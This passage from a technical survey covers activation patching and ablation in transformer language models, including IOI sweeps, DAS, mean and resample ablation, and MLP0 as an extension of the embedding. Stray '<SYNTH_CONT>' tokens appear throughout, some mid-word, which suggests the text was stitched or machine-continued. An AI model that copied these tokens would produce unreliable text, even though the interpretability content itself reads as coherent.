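In the lower half of the network, almost all of the effect is at the second name. Around blocks 7 and 8, it fades there and appears at the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction. These two blocks contain the S-Inhibition heads, which pass information from the second name to the end of the sentence.

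The effect barely changes over the first seven blocks, even though the model does relevant computation in them. Heads such as 0.10 add a signal that the name has occurred before, so by the middle of the network the state at the second name contains both the name and this signal, and a patch transfers both. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the later heads use the repetition signal. A different model could instead copy the name "John" to the last token in blocks 7 and 8, and only then exclude that name from the possible outputs. Both models would produce the same grid, because the sweep tracks where the information about the second name is, not what the model computes from it.

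The same shift appears in larger models. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) replaced hidden states layer by layer in OLMo-2-13B, using pairs of prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". The position where replacement was effective moved from the subject to the final token in deeper layers.

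They also tried to predict the patched states without running the second prompt. For each layer, they fitted a formula that expresses a hidden state as a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a word with a grammatical role, and used it to calculate how the state should change when the subject changes. These patches had almost the same effects as ordinary ones across the whole grid, with a correlation of 0.9998. This is a weak test in the lowest layers, because the difference between the two states at the subject token is little more than the difference between two word embeddings. Agreement in the middle layers is better evidence that the states have this structure.

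### When later tokens stop depending on earlier ones

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states of all tokens except the current one, rather than one state at a time as in a sweep, to find the depth after which a model no longer needs them. They tested three general models with 32 blocks each (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) and used Llemma 7B, a model tuned for mathematics, for arithmetic.

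They destroyed the earlier states in two ways. One was to put random vectors of the same length in their place at layer k, and the other was to shuffle each state's coordinates. In both cases the blocks above k then ran as usual. A third intervention, freezing, kept the content but stopped its development. Every block above k received the earlier tokens' states as they were at layer k:

hⱼ(l) := hⱼ(k) for every l > k and every earlier position j

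The depth at which each intervention became harmless varied with the task:

| Task | Freezing | Random or shuffled states |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of 194 countries | From about layer 15 | From about layers 20 to 25 |
| Sums of single digits (Llemma) | From layer 16 | Only in the top 10 percent of layers |
| Questions about a paragraph | From about layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | From layers 25 to 27 in Llama 2, never fully in the others |
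| News summaries | From about layer 20 in Llama 2 and near the top in Yi, never fully in Mistral | Near the top in Yi, never in the others |

Performance often fell to chance below these depths. Random vectors at the bottom of the network make this inevitable because they erase the rest of the prompt.

Failure after freezing is more informative, because the words are still available. On the capitals task, Llama 2 performed near chance when the researchers froze the earlier tokens at layer 8 or below, which suggests that those tokens need more than eight blocks of processing before the model can answer from them. The true number may be lower, because freezing also creates a mismatch that never occurs in training. For example, freezing at layer 2 forces the heads in block 20 to use states from layer 2, and this may cause some of the drop in performance.

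The team then swapped in meaningful hidden states, replacing those of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those of "France" from another prompt, one layer at a time. All three general models answered "Paris" when the swap was below a certain layer and "Rome" when it was above. The transition was roughly two thirds of the way up the model and sharp, much like the one in the IOI sweep.

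Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it mainly at the current position. Their arithmetic results fit this conclusion less well. When the researchers removed attention from a chosen layer and every layer above it, the models could often still do the language tasks if that layer was high enough, but Llemma's accuracy on arithmetic fell to chance whichever layer they chose. A model may need earlier tokens until almost the last layer if every one of them matters for the answer.

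### Rhymes, instructions and personas

More recent studies replace hidden states to look for information that no single word in the prompt expresses directly, such as a plan for the end of a line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave 14 models the first line of a rhyming couplet, for example one ending in "fright". They replaced a hidden state with one from a prompt ending in "fear" and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". They did this at every layer, at either the rhyme word or the line break after it, using five pairs of words and 20 sampled completions per pair.

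Patching the early layers at the rhyme word worked well in most of the models. This alone is not evidence of planning, since replacing a word's hidden state in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word. A model that selected its rhyme only at the last moment would show the same effect. It would be evidence of planning if the effect shifted to the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.

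Only Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 blocks, showed that shift. Around layer 30, the rhyme word lost its influence and the line break gained it. The effect of patching the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of completions took the new rhyme. The 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78 percent because results differed a good deal among the five word pairs. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Yet in the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the token after it. These models thus encode the rhyme at the line break, but most of them seem to take it from the original word when generating the rhyme.

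An instruction spans many words, so it is less obvious which state to replace. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They ran OLMo-2 models on an instruction such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color" followed by an animal, then ran them again with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction. In the second run, they copied the full stop's state from the first run into the filler token and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking.

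Replacing the state at one layer helped only a little, but replacing it at two layers often helped more than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers call this superadditive and take it as evidence that the states interact nonlinearly. For the question of whether an animal can fly, the best pairs in the 1-billion-parameter model included layers 3 and 4, and layers 3 and 7.

Some of the effect may come from the measure, which is the reciprocal of the answer's rank. Suppose two patches each divide the rank by ten, so that either one alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10 and both together move it to rank 1. Either patch alone raises the score by 0.09, but the pair raises it by 0.99. The statistical test also used the ten best pairs for each task, which favours large joint effects. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the logits, so the measure can't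 be the whole explanation.

The architecture suggests why the two patches interact. The patch at layer 7 overwrites the effect of the layer 3 patch at that position, so the layer 3 patch can add something only through the question tokens, which attend to the filler token in the blocks between the two layers. If the model needs the instruction both in those blocks and in higher ones, either patch alone supplies only part of what it needs. This is the AND structure from the discussion of denoising, and a sweep that patches one layer at a time will underestimate the importance of both layers.

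Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied the effect of changing a single word in the instructions. They told Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to answer as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student", and gave it multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. On average, personas with negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. For patching, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other.

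The researchers replaced the outputs of whole MLP or attention modules, not the full hidden state. The MLPs of blocks 0 to 2 and the attention modules of blocks 8 to 10 had the largest effects. For MLP0, patching only the persona word worked nearly as well as patching every position, and the effect at that word declined quickly in later blocks. None of the early MLPs affected the output directly, so their influence must pass through later modules. Several attention heads in the middle of the network also attended less to words for race or colour after the researchers replaced the early MLP outputs at those words.

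Poonia and Jain argue that early MLPs process meaning as well as syntax, since the two prompts have the same grammatical structure. The experiment shows that MLP0's output at the persona word affects the answer, but not that MLP0 computes what the word implies about a student. If MLP0 merely added a different fixed vector for each word, later modules could derive the meaning from that vector, and the patch would have the same effect. The result therefore supports a weaker claim than semantic processing, namely that the early MLPs' output carries more than syntax because it identifies the word.

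### Early patches that have no effect

A patch can fail to change the output because the patched state plays no part in the behaviour, or because the replacement state is nearly identical to the original. Patching adds the difference h_s − h_b to the state, where h_b is the state in the run being patched (the base) and h_s is the state in the run that supplies the replacement (the source). If information about the changed word has not yet reached the position, this difference is zero or close to zero, so the patch can hardly change the output, whatever role the position plays later.

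In Gemma-3-27B, for example, patching the line break in early layers has no effect, although this position controls the rhyme in later layers. A researcher who stopped the sweep at layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the line break was irrelevant.

This also limits the use of early patches as controls. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) played recordings of speech to language models and asked, for instance, whether the speaker sounded happy or sad. They then replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a recording of the opposite kind. At a late layer (26 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 25 in Phi-4-multimodal), this patch shifted the log-odds of the answer by 0.5 to 3.4 in the expected direction. At layer 1, it shifted them by 0.00. Peng and Nuchged took this to show that swapping hidden states does not by itself change the answer.

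At layer 1, the answer position holds the same token of the same prompt in both runs, and very little information about the recording can have reached it, so the patch replaces a vector with a near copy of itself. The patch's lack of effect confirms that information about the tone of voice reaches this position later, but it can't rule out that any large change to the state would shift the answer.

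To rule that out, a control has to change the state substantially. Ma and Rui replaced the state at the rhyme word with a vector of zeros in one control, and with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather in another. Neither control made the models produce the target rhyme at any layer. For the pair "fright" and "fear", the real patch produced the target rhyme in up to 96 percent of completions in Gemma-3-27B and 90 percent in Qwen3-32B. This shows that the effect depends on what the new state contains and not just on the disturbance.

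In a further control, Peng and Nuchged replaced the states at every position of the late layer, and the results were irregular. In one comparison on Phi-4, swapping the states in either direction moved the answer the same way, by 3.19 and 1.65. If each recording's states had completely replaced the other's, the two runs would have exchanged outputs, and the shifts would have been equal and opposite. This may be because the recordings had different numbers of tokens, so the positions did not line up.

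When a word with two meanings appears in two prompts, the token is the same and only the context differs. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped hidden states between two contexts of words such as "bank" in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They then measured how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens matched those of the source prompt. The overlap averaged 23 to 41 percent after patches in early layers, 56 to 79 percent in middle layers and 93 to 97 percent in late layers.

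The low figure for early layers means that patching had almost no effect, since Scott and colleagues had selected pairs whose top ten predictions already overlapped by up to 40 percent. This is also expected from the architecture. At layer 0, "bank" has the same embedding in both contexts if it is at the same position, so exchanging the two states changes nothing. The blocks above then add meaning from the surrounding words, which the patch does not change.

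The high figure for late layers is equally predictable if the patched position is the one that produces the prediction, because the logits are computed from that state. The patched position must at least come after the words that differ. One of the printed examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing", and a left-to-right model has the same state at "bank" in both sentences at every layer. Only the results for the middle layers are informative about the models, because they show how gradually the context enters the state.

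A patch can also come too late. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) swapped hidden states between versions of a model from before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. Both versions received the same prompts, which asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which measures how well they separate the two kinds of text. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to order them the wrong way round. On textbook summaries, the model Apertus scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it.

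Replacing the original model's hidden states at the text tokens with those of the fine-tuned model lowered the original model's score to between 0.21 and 0.33 at layers 2 to 12. From layer 14 upwards, the same replacement had no effect, while replacing the states of the question after the text transferred the whole difference between the models. Testing only the upper layers would have suggested that fine-tuning had not changed the representation of the text. Laubrock points out that by layer 16 the later positions have already taken in information from the original text states, so replacing the text states no longer makes a difference. In a second model, OLMo 2, replacing the text states transferred none of the difference at any layer tested, which is stronger evidence that they were not responsible for it in that model.

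In ordinary patching, replacing every state at a layer reproduces the donor's answer, but this is not necessarily true when the donor is another version of the model, because the blocks above that layer have different weights. When Laubrock joined the first eight blocks of the fine-tuned Apertus to the upper blocks of the original, the combination scored −0.50, well below both versions. A change that fine-tuning made in the early blocks can therefore have a different effect without the changes it made in the upper blocks.

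### Replacing part of a hidden state

Replacing a whole state transfers everything in it, which is why the IOI sweep couldn't separate the name from the signal that the name had occurred before. A researcher who suspects that a particular variable occupies only some directions of the state can replace just those:

h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b)

The k rows of the matrix R are orthogonal unit vectors. Multiplying the difference between the states by R gives k numbers, one for each direction, and multiplying these by Rᵀ gives a vector the size of the hidden state. The patched state therefore matches the source along the k directions and the base along every direction orthogonal to them. If k equals the number of coordinates, RᵀR is the identity matrix and the formula gives the ordinary patch. If the rows are coordinate axes, the formula replaces individual neurons.

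Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by training. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might be carrying out. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 blocks. They prompted the model to say yes only if an item's price was between two given amounts. One proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true.

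Suppose the base prompt has a range of 1.30 to 8.55 dollars and a price of 9.50, so the right answer is no. The source prompt has a range of 2.00 to 7.00 and a price of 3.50. If the algorithm runs on the base prompt but takes the result of the upper-bound check from the source, both checks are true and it answers yes. The researcher makes the corresponding patch in the network with the current R and compares the network's answer with "yes". Gradient descent then adjusts R to make "yes" more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed. After training on many such pairs, the researcher calculates the score, which is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

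In the original version of DAS, the researcher has to choose k and may have to try many values. Wu and colleagues made it trainable. They rotate the whole state with a square matrix and give each variable a band of the rotated coordinates, between boundaries bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁. Coordinate i takes its value from the source in the proportion

sigmoid((i − bⱼ)/β) · sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β)

This is near 1 inside the band and near 0 outside it. Lowering β during training sharpens the edges until each coordinate comes entirely from one run or the other.

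The team trained a separate rotation at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, for each position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Alpaca answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. For the algorithm with two checks, and for a simpler one that represents only the lower-bound check, the best scores matched or exceeded 85 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random rotations. Two other algorithms, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that treats the range as a single variable, reached about 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for random rotations.

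The high scores formed two clusters in the grid, one in lower layers near the start of the price and the other in higher layers near the end of the prompt. The information seems to move towards the final position, as in the IOI sweep, but here it is the result of a comparison rather than the identity of a word.

Before block 0 runs, the state at a digit depends only on that digit and its position, so it can't contain the result of a check, which requires both the price and the bound. The model's output after a swap there could still match the algorithm's fairly often, because moving a high digit into the base prompt tends to put the price above the lower bound, and a source prompt with a high price will usually have passed that check too. At low layers, a score somewhat above the random baseline may therefore come from changing the input. Only a score close to the model's own accuracy supports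 the claim that the state contains the result of the check.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise a more general objection, that a partial patch found by the search can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use for the task. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, and is (−1, 0) for the base prompt and (1, 0) for the source prompt. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later module uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 in both prompts. Replacing the whole state therefore gives (1, 0) and does not change the answer.

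We now replace only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched state is (0, 1). The patch changes the second coordinate, and the answer changes. A researcher would conclude that the diagonal represents the variable, although the model never uses the second coordinate to tell the two prompts apart. DAS is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for directions that have the desired effect on the output.

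Makelov and colleagues found such a case on the IOI task, in the MLP of block 8 in GPT-2 small. The direction they trained strongly affected the answer, but the effect largely vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix cancels. They did not reject the method altogether, and they also describe a direction in the same model's residual stream that agreed with the known circuit.

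Wu, Geiger and several co-authors replied in 2024. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They also argue that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point has some merit. A variable may change the state along a different direction from the one later modules respond to, so even a sound patch may include a part that those modules ignore. Finding such a part therefore does not prove that the explanation is wrong.

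Comparing the partial patch with a whole-state patch at the same place reveals the problem in the two-coordinate example, because only the partial patch has an effect. The comparison is less useful at the bottom of the network. When two prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's entire state at layer 0 always transfers the answer, so a partial patch there can never be the only one that works. The partial patch may still create a mixture of two embeddings that corresponds to no token, and such an off-distribution state could activate an unused pathway.

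## Removing the first layer or parts of it

Activation patching replaces one piece of information with another, while ablation removes a component's contribution to measure how much worse the model performs without it. Deleting block 0 hurts performance far more than deleting a block from the middle of the network.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A researcher can remove a component by overwriting what it adds to the residual stream. If m(x) is the component's output on input x, the usual replacements are:

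- Zero ablation: m(x) := 0
- Mean ablation: m(x) := the average of m(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′
- Resample ablation: m(x) := m(x′) for one random input x′

Zero ablation of a whole block leaves the hidden state as it was, so h(l) = h(l−1).

Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Suppose that a module's output along some direction always lies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and that a later module has learned to subtract 10. The later module normally gets a result between −1 and 1. Zero ablation changes the result to −10, a value that never occurred in training, while mean ablation changes it to 0.

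The same problem arises when a researcher removes a single direction from a hidden state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces h with h + P(h̄ − h), where h̄ is the average state and P projects onto the direction. This erases the variation along that direction but keeps the average.

Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set, so its effect depends on the set chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, in which the subject always appears twice, ablating a head that signals the repetition would have left that signal in place. An average can also be off-distribution. If a module outputs +5 for singular nouns and −5 for plural ones, the mean is about 0, which no noun produces.

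Resample ablation avoids this, because the model produced the new value on real text. But the new value may not fit the rest of the hidden state. If MLP0's output for "Paris" replaces its output for "dog", the residual stream contains the embedding of "dog" and the MLP0 output for "Paris". Resampling also adds wrong information, which may push the model towards a different answer.

The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by about 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean ablation. This difference is within the spread between samples.

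This assumption is less safe in block 0, whose output feeds every later module. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed single heads in a small transformer with four blocks. By the end of training, zeroing any head in block 0 raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of 22 to 40. The paper warns that zeroing gives the later layers inputs they never saw in training, and that mean ablation would be a more faithful test. Early in training, however, zeroing any one head raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats, so zeroing a head in block 0 becomes destructive only once the model has learned to use that head's output.

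### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, in turn and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other caused what they call a nearly imperceptible increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. They note that earlier researchers had found the same pattern in image classifiers with residual connections.

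They explain this robustness by treating each block as a small correction to a running prediction. Let F_j be the update that block j adds to the state h_j, and let ℒ(h) be the loss if the model made its prediction directly from h. To a first approximation,

ℒ(h_final) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + Σ_j ⟨F_j, ∂ℒ/∂h_j⟩

where the sum covers the blocks from l upwards. A block lowers the loss if its update points against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, this was true at least 95 percent of the time at every layer, although the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in size. If many blocks each make a small contribution of this kind, the model can lose one of them cheaply. The formula takes the later updates as fixed, though, and deleting a block changes their inputs. Presumably the later updates change little when a middle block is missing and a great deal when block 0 is.

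Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a similar test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They either deleted a layer or swapped it with an adjacent one, then counted how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's. Except for interventions at the ends of the network, the top predictions matched 72 to 95 percent of the time, without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one.

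Deleting the first block or exchanging it with the second severely damaged the models' predictions. The models spread their probability over many tokens instead of always predicting the same one. The exchange is more informative than the deletion because both blocks still run, but block 1 receives raw embeddings and block 0 receives a state that block 1 has already changed. The failure must therefore come from giving the blocks inputs they were not trained on. Exchanging the last two blocks was similarly harmful in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged.

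These results are also relevant to the dispute over where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues had mentioned the damage from swapping layers as a difficulty for the idea that an edit can add a fact at many depths. That difficulty is smaller if swapping neighbouring middle layers does little damage.

When researchers remove many components at once, the sensitivity of the lower network extends beyond block 0. Falcon-H1 combines attention with state-space modules, another mechanism for carrying information along the text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed all the state-space modules from one third of its layers. Removing them from the lowest third reduced the score on MMLU, a test with four options per question, from 56.8 percent to 25.5, which is about chance. Removing them from the highest third reduced it only to 53.8. The middle third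 also mattered, since removing its attention modules reduced the score on GSM8K to zero.

### Removing MLP0

Most evidence on which part of block 0 matters concerns its MLP. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated each MLP of GPT-2 small in turn on the IOI task. Removing MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, which is 3.56 in the intact model, while removing any other MLP had little effect.

The negative logit difference means that the damaged model preferred the name that occurs twice. A model that could no longer tell the two names apart would average a difference of about zero, so the damaged model still distinguished them, perhaps using the embeddings that the ablation left in the residual stream.

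The reference set also limited what the ablation removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template, in which words such as "When" and "gave" never change. If they treated MLPs as they treated heads, MLP0's output at those words stayed close to normal, and the ablation mainly removed the information it carried about the names, places and objects.

Removing the other MLPs one at a time understates their importance. When Wang and colleagues removed all eleven together and kept MLP0, the logit difference fell to −1.1, about as low as after removing MLP0 alone. MLP0 stands out in the individual tests partly because no other MLP can compensate for its loss.

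Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts that contain a sequence, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. They measured the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last member shown. To remove an MLP, they replaced its output with its average over prompts whose sequence members were in random order. The figures give the share of the logit difference that the model lost:

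| MLP removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 63% | 96% | 85% |
| Block 1 | 9% | 35% | 8% |
| Block 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |

MLP0 and the MLP of block 9 look equally important here, but further evidence supports a task-specific role only for the block 9 MLP. Lan and colleagues converted the hidden state after each block into vocabulary scores. In 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, the top word changed at block 9 from the last member of the sequence to the next one. They found no comparable change at MLP0 and suggest that it may act as a further embedding of the tokens.

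Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) removed parts of GPT-2 more selectively in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. They looked for where the model computes whether a noun is singular or plural. For each module, they trained a mask that selects a small set of neurons whose combined output separates singular nouns from plural ones. They then disabled those neurons and tested whether the model still gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after phrases such as "the farmer near the parents".

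The mask was trained on the last noun, "parents", but the verb has to agree with "farmer", so the test depends on the selected neurons detecting grammatical number in nouns generally. In GPT-2 small, disabling the selected neurons in MLP0 reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance. Disabling same-sized random sets of other MLP0 neurons did not.

The random sets make this better evidence than removing all of MLP0, because they show that damage of that size doesn't always cause the failure. But the selected neurons may also carry much else about a noun besides its number. Lepori and colleagues checked that the model still predicted sensible kinds of words after they removed a different set of neurons, in the attention module of block 6, but they don't report such a check for MLP0. In GPT-2 medium, the largest drops came from the MLPs of blocks 0 and 1, and random sets did more harm in block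 0, so the result there is less clearly about grammatical number.

### MLP0 as an extension of the embedding

One explanation for these results is that MLP0 finishes embedding each token, converting its initial vector from the embedding table into one that later layers use to identify the token.

GPT-2 has a particular reason to need such a step, because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute the logits. If e_a is the embedding of token a, a model with no blocks would give token b, following a, the logit

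e_b · e_a

apart from position and normalisation. The product is the same in both directions, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama". A token's product with itself also tends to be large, which would make the model repeat the current word. A transformation early in the network can remove both problems.

This can't fully explain why the first layer is important, since Pythia has separate input and output matrices and also fails without its first block. A table of embeddings may be too limited a starting point for the later layers, whatever the output matrix is.

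In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-2 small still needs the original embedding after MLP0 has run. They let block 0 process each token as usual, then subtracted the token's embedding from the residual stream before block 1. Over 1,024 positions from each of 3,000 documents, the average loss was 3.044, compared with 3.047 for the unaltered model. The improvement is too small to matter much, but the loss should have risen if any later module depended on the original embedding.

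Block 1 and the layers above it must therefore get the token's identity from what block 0 adds. The test does not show that MLP0 alone supplies it, because block 0's attention heads can also attend to the current token and copy information about it.

Evidence from later heads points to MLP0 more directly. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7, which lowers the logit of words that already appear in the text. They ran MLP0 on a single token's embedding, without attention, and fed the output to the head. For 85 percent of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On IOI sentences, they also split the head's preference for one name over the other into contributions from each earlier component. Among components at the names' own positions, MLP0 contributed most.

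In some other architectures, the description of MLP0 as an extended embedding is literally true. GPT-2's blocks run attention first and then the MLP, so MLP0's input includes information from other tokens. Pythia and GPT-J run the two modules in parallel, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) writes out the consequence for GPT-J. In both, the input to MLP0 lacks the attention term aᵢ(1):

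mᵢ(1) = MLP(hᵢ(0))

Both parallel models use rotary position embeddings, so hᵢ(0) depends only on the token. MLP0 therefore gives a token the same output wherever it occurs, and a table with one entry per token could replace MLP0 without changing the model's output. Lad and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Pythia and describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

Restoring MLP0's clean output at a noised token gives the later layers a second, undamaged record of which token it is. This may explain why some causal traces in GPT-J peak in the lowest blocks.

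### Early MLPs above block 0

Models also depend on early MLPs other than MLP0. When the tokenizer splits a word, zeroing block 1's MLP does about as much damage as zeroing MLP0, according to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026).

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues cancelled the MLP updates at a subject's last token, several consecutive layers at a time. To measure the effect, they converted the hidden state at that token into vocabulary scores and counted how many of the top-scoring words were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs removed most of the related words, while cancelling attention modules had a smaller effect. They concluded that early MLPs add the subject's attributes to its representation.

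This measure is closer to the proposed mechanism than a drop in accuracy would be, because it is taken from the representation that the MLPs are supposed to enrich. But the result could have another explanation. Cancelling a run of layers from the bottom also cancels MLP0, and without its output the next few MLPs may not be able to identify the subject. They would then add few attributes even if all the stored associations were in higher layers. Cancelling the same number of layers from block 1 upwards would distinguish the two explanations.

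*More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) studies unstable training in a newer model, Google's Gemma 4. Lee zeroed MLP outputs in the 12-billion-parameter version, which has 48 blocks, while it located liver lesions in CT scans, a task it had no special training for. With all MLPs intact, its average loss on 80 answers was 0.653.

Zeroing the MLPs of blocks 4 to 6 at the image tokens raised the loss to 1.274 and made all 80 answers worse. The same intervention raised the loss by less than 0.1 in most of the three-block groups that Lee tested between blocks 10 and 30, and slightly lowered it in blocks 28 to 30. The effect was larger again near the top, where zeroing the MLPs of blocks 40 to 42 gave a loss of 1.030. This resembles the pattern that Lad and colleagues found for whole layers.

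However, the middle MLPs were dispensable only at the image tokens. Zeroing blocks 19 to 21 at the text tokens raised the loss to 1.331, more than zeroing blocks 4 to 6 did at the image tokens. Averaging over all positions would have hidden this difference.

Lee's results don't show what MLP0 does in Gemma 4, because the lowest group in the experiment starts at block 4 and Lee tested early MLPs only at image tokens. Image tokens are also a special case, because this version of the model has no separate vision encoder and its lower blocks receive barely processed image patches. The early MLPs may have to do work on these patches that an embedding table and MLP0 would do for words.

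### Whether MLP0 belongs to the circuit

If removing a component destroys a behaviour, the behaviour depends on that component, but whether the component belongs to the circuit depends on how the circuit is defined. Lan and colleagues keep any component whose removal takes performance below 80 percent, which puts MLP0 in the circuits for numerals, number words and months. Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit from attention heads alone and left the MLPs running. Their diagram therefore omits MLP0, even though the circuit gives the wrong name without it.

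Neither choice is wrong, but deleting block 0 ruins even the prediction of ordinary text, and a component that every task needs explains little about any particular task.

Comparing the effects of a removal across tasks can reveal a more specific role. Removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on GSM8K by about 40 percent, but lowered scores on general tasks by only 1 percent. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 percent. The studies of MLP0 in GPT-2 small do not report the corresponding loss on general text, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage is specific to names, numbers or grammar.

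A more direct control would replace MLP0's output with a value that depends on the token alone. For each token t in the vocabulary, the researcher averages MLP0's output over many occurrences of t in varied text, and calls the result m̄(t). In the test run, the output at every position becomes

mᵢ(1) := m̄(xᵢ)

One form of mean ablation replaces MLP0's output with a separate average for each token. This preserves what MLP0 contributes about the token and removes what it computes from the context. The researcher then compares the result with an ordinary ablation. Suppose that the logit difference on IOI is 3.6 in the intact model, −1 without MLP0 and 3.4 with the token averages. The averages recover (3.4 + 1)/(3.6 + 1), or 96 percent, of the loss. Nearly all the damage from removing MLP0 would then come from losing what it contributes about each token. If the averages recovered only a third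 of the loss, MLP0's use of context would have to matter for the task.

MLP0 could still matter to the task even if recovery were high. Whether a noun is plural is a property of the token, so this control could leave the neurons that Lepori and colleagues found almost unchanged, and those neurons could still supply what the agreement circuit needs. The control separates processing of the token from processing of the context, but finding out which property of the token matters still requires a test like theirs.

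In Pythia and GPT-J, replacing MLP0's output with its average for that token changes nothing, because the output already depends only on the token. In GPT-2, attention runs before MLP0, so the effect of this control is uncertain, and none of the studies that removed MLP0 ran it on MLP0's whole output.

McDougall and colleagues ran a narrower version in GPT-2 small, on the vectors that head 10.7 uses to decide where to attend. They chose texts on which the head was especially useful, and in each text they chose the two tokens it attended to most. They kept only the part of the head's input at those tokens that points in the same direction as MLP0's output for the token alone. The median attention weight fell by 0.09, which is large relative to the average weight of 0.21, and they concluded that the token-only vector does not faithfully reproduce the head's behaviour.

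They then computed a better token-only vector by running the model with every attention head restricted to the current token and the start-of-text token. This vector includes what all the blocks below block 10 do with the token, and it reduced the median drop to 0.06. Part of the original drop therefore came from leaving out what the layers after MLP0 do with the token. The rest may come from losing context that entered in any of the first ten blocks, so the experiment doesn't show how much context MLP0 contributes.

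## Swapping attention and MLP outputs between matched words

Patching an early module's output between closely matched inputs can reveal more about what the module computes than removing it does. Many words suit this kind of experiment because the tokenizer splits them into pieces that mean little on their own, which the model has to combine into one representation of the word. Researchers call this process detokenization, and Lad and colleagues place it first in their proposed stages of inference.

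### The same word as one token or two

Llama 2's tokenizer turns "table" into one token, but its vocabulary also contains " ta" and "ble", so a researcher can feed the model those two tokens instead. The model then has to assemble a word that it normally receives whole, and the one-token run provides the hidden state it should reach. Most patching experiments have no such reference, so researchers can only compare final answers.

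In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter use the one-token run to measure how well a model reassembles a split word. They run the word both ways, each time after nothing but a start-of-text token, and take the hidden state at the word's last position after the second-to-last block. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two states:

canonicity = (h_split · h_single) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_single‖)

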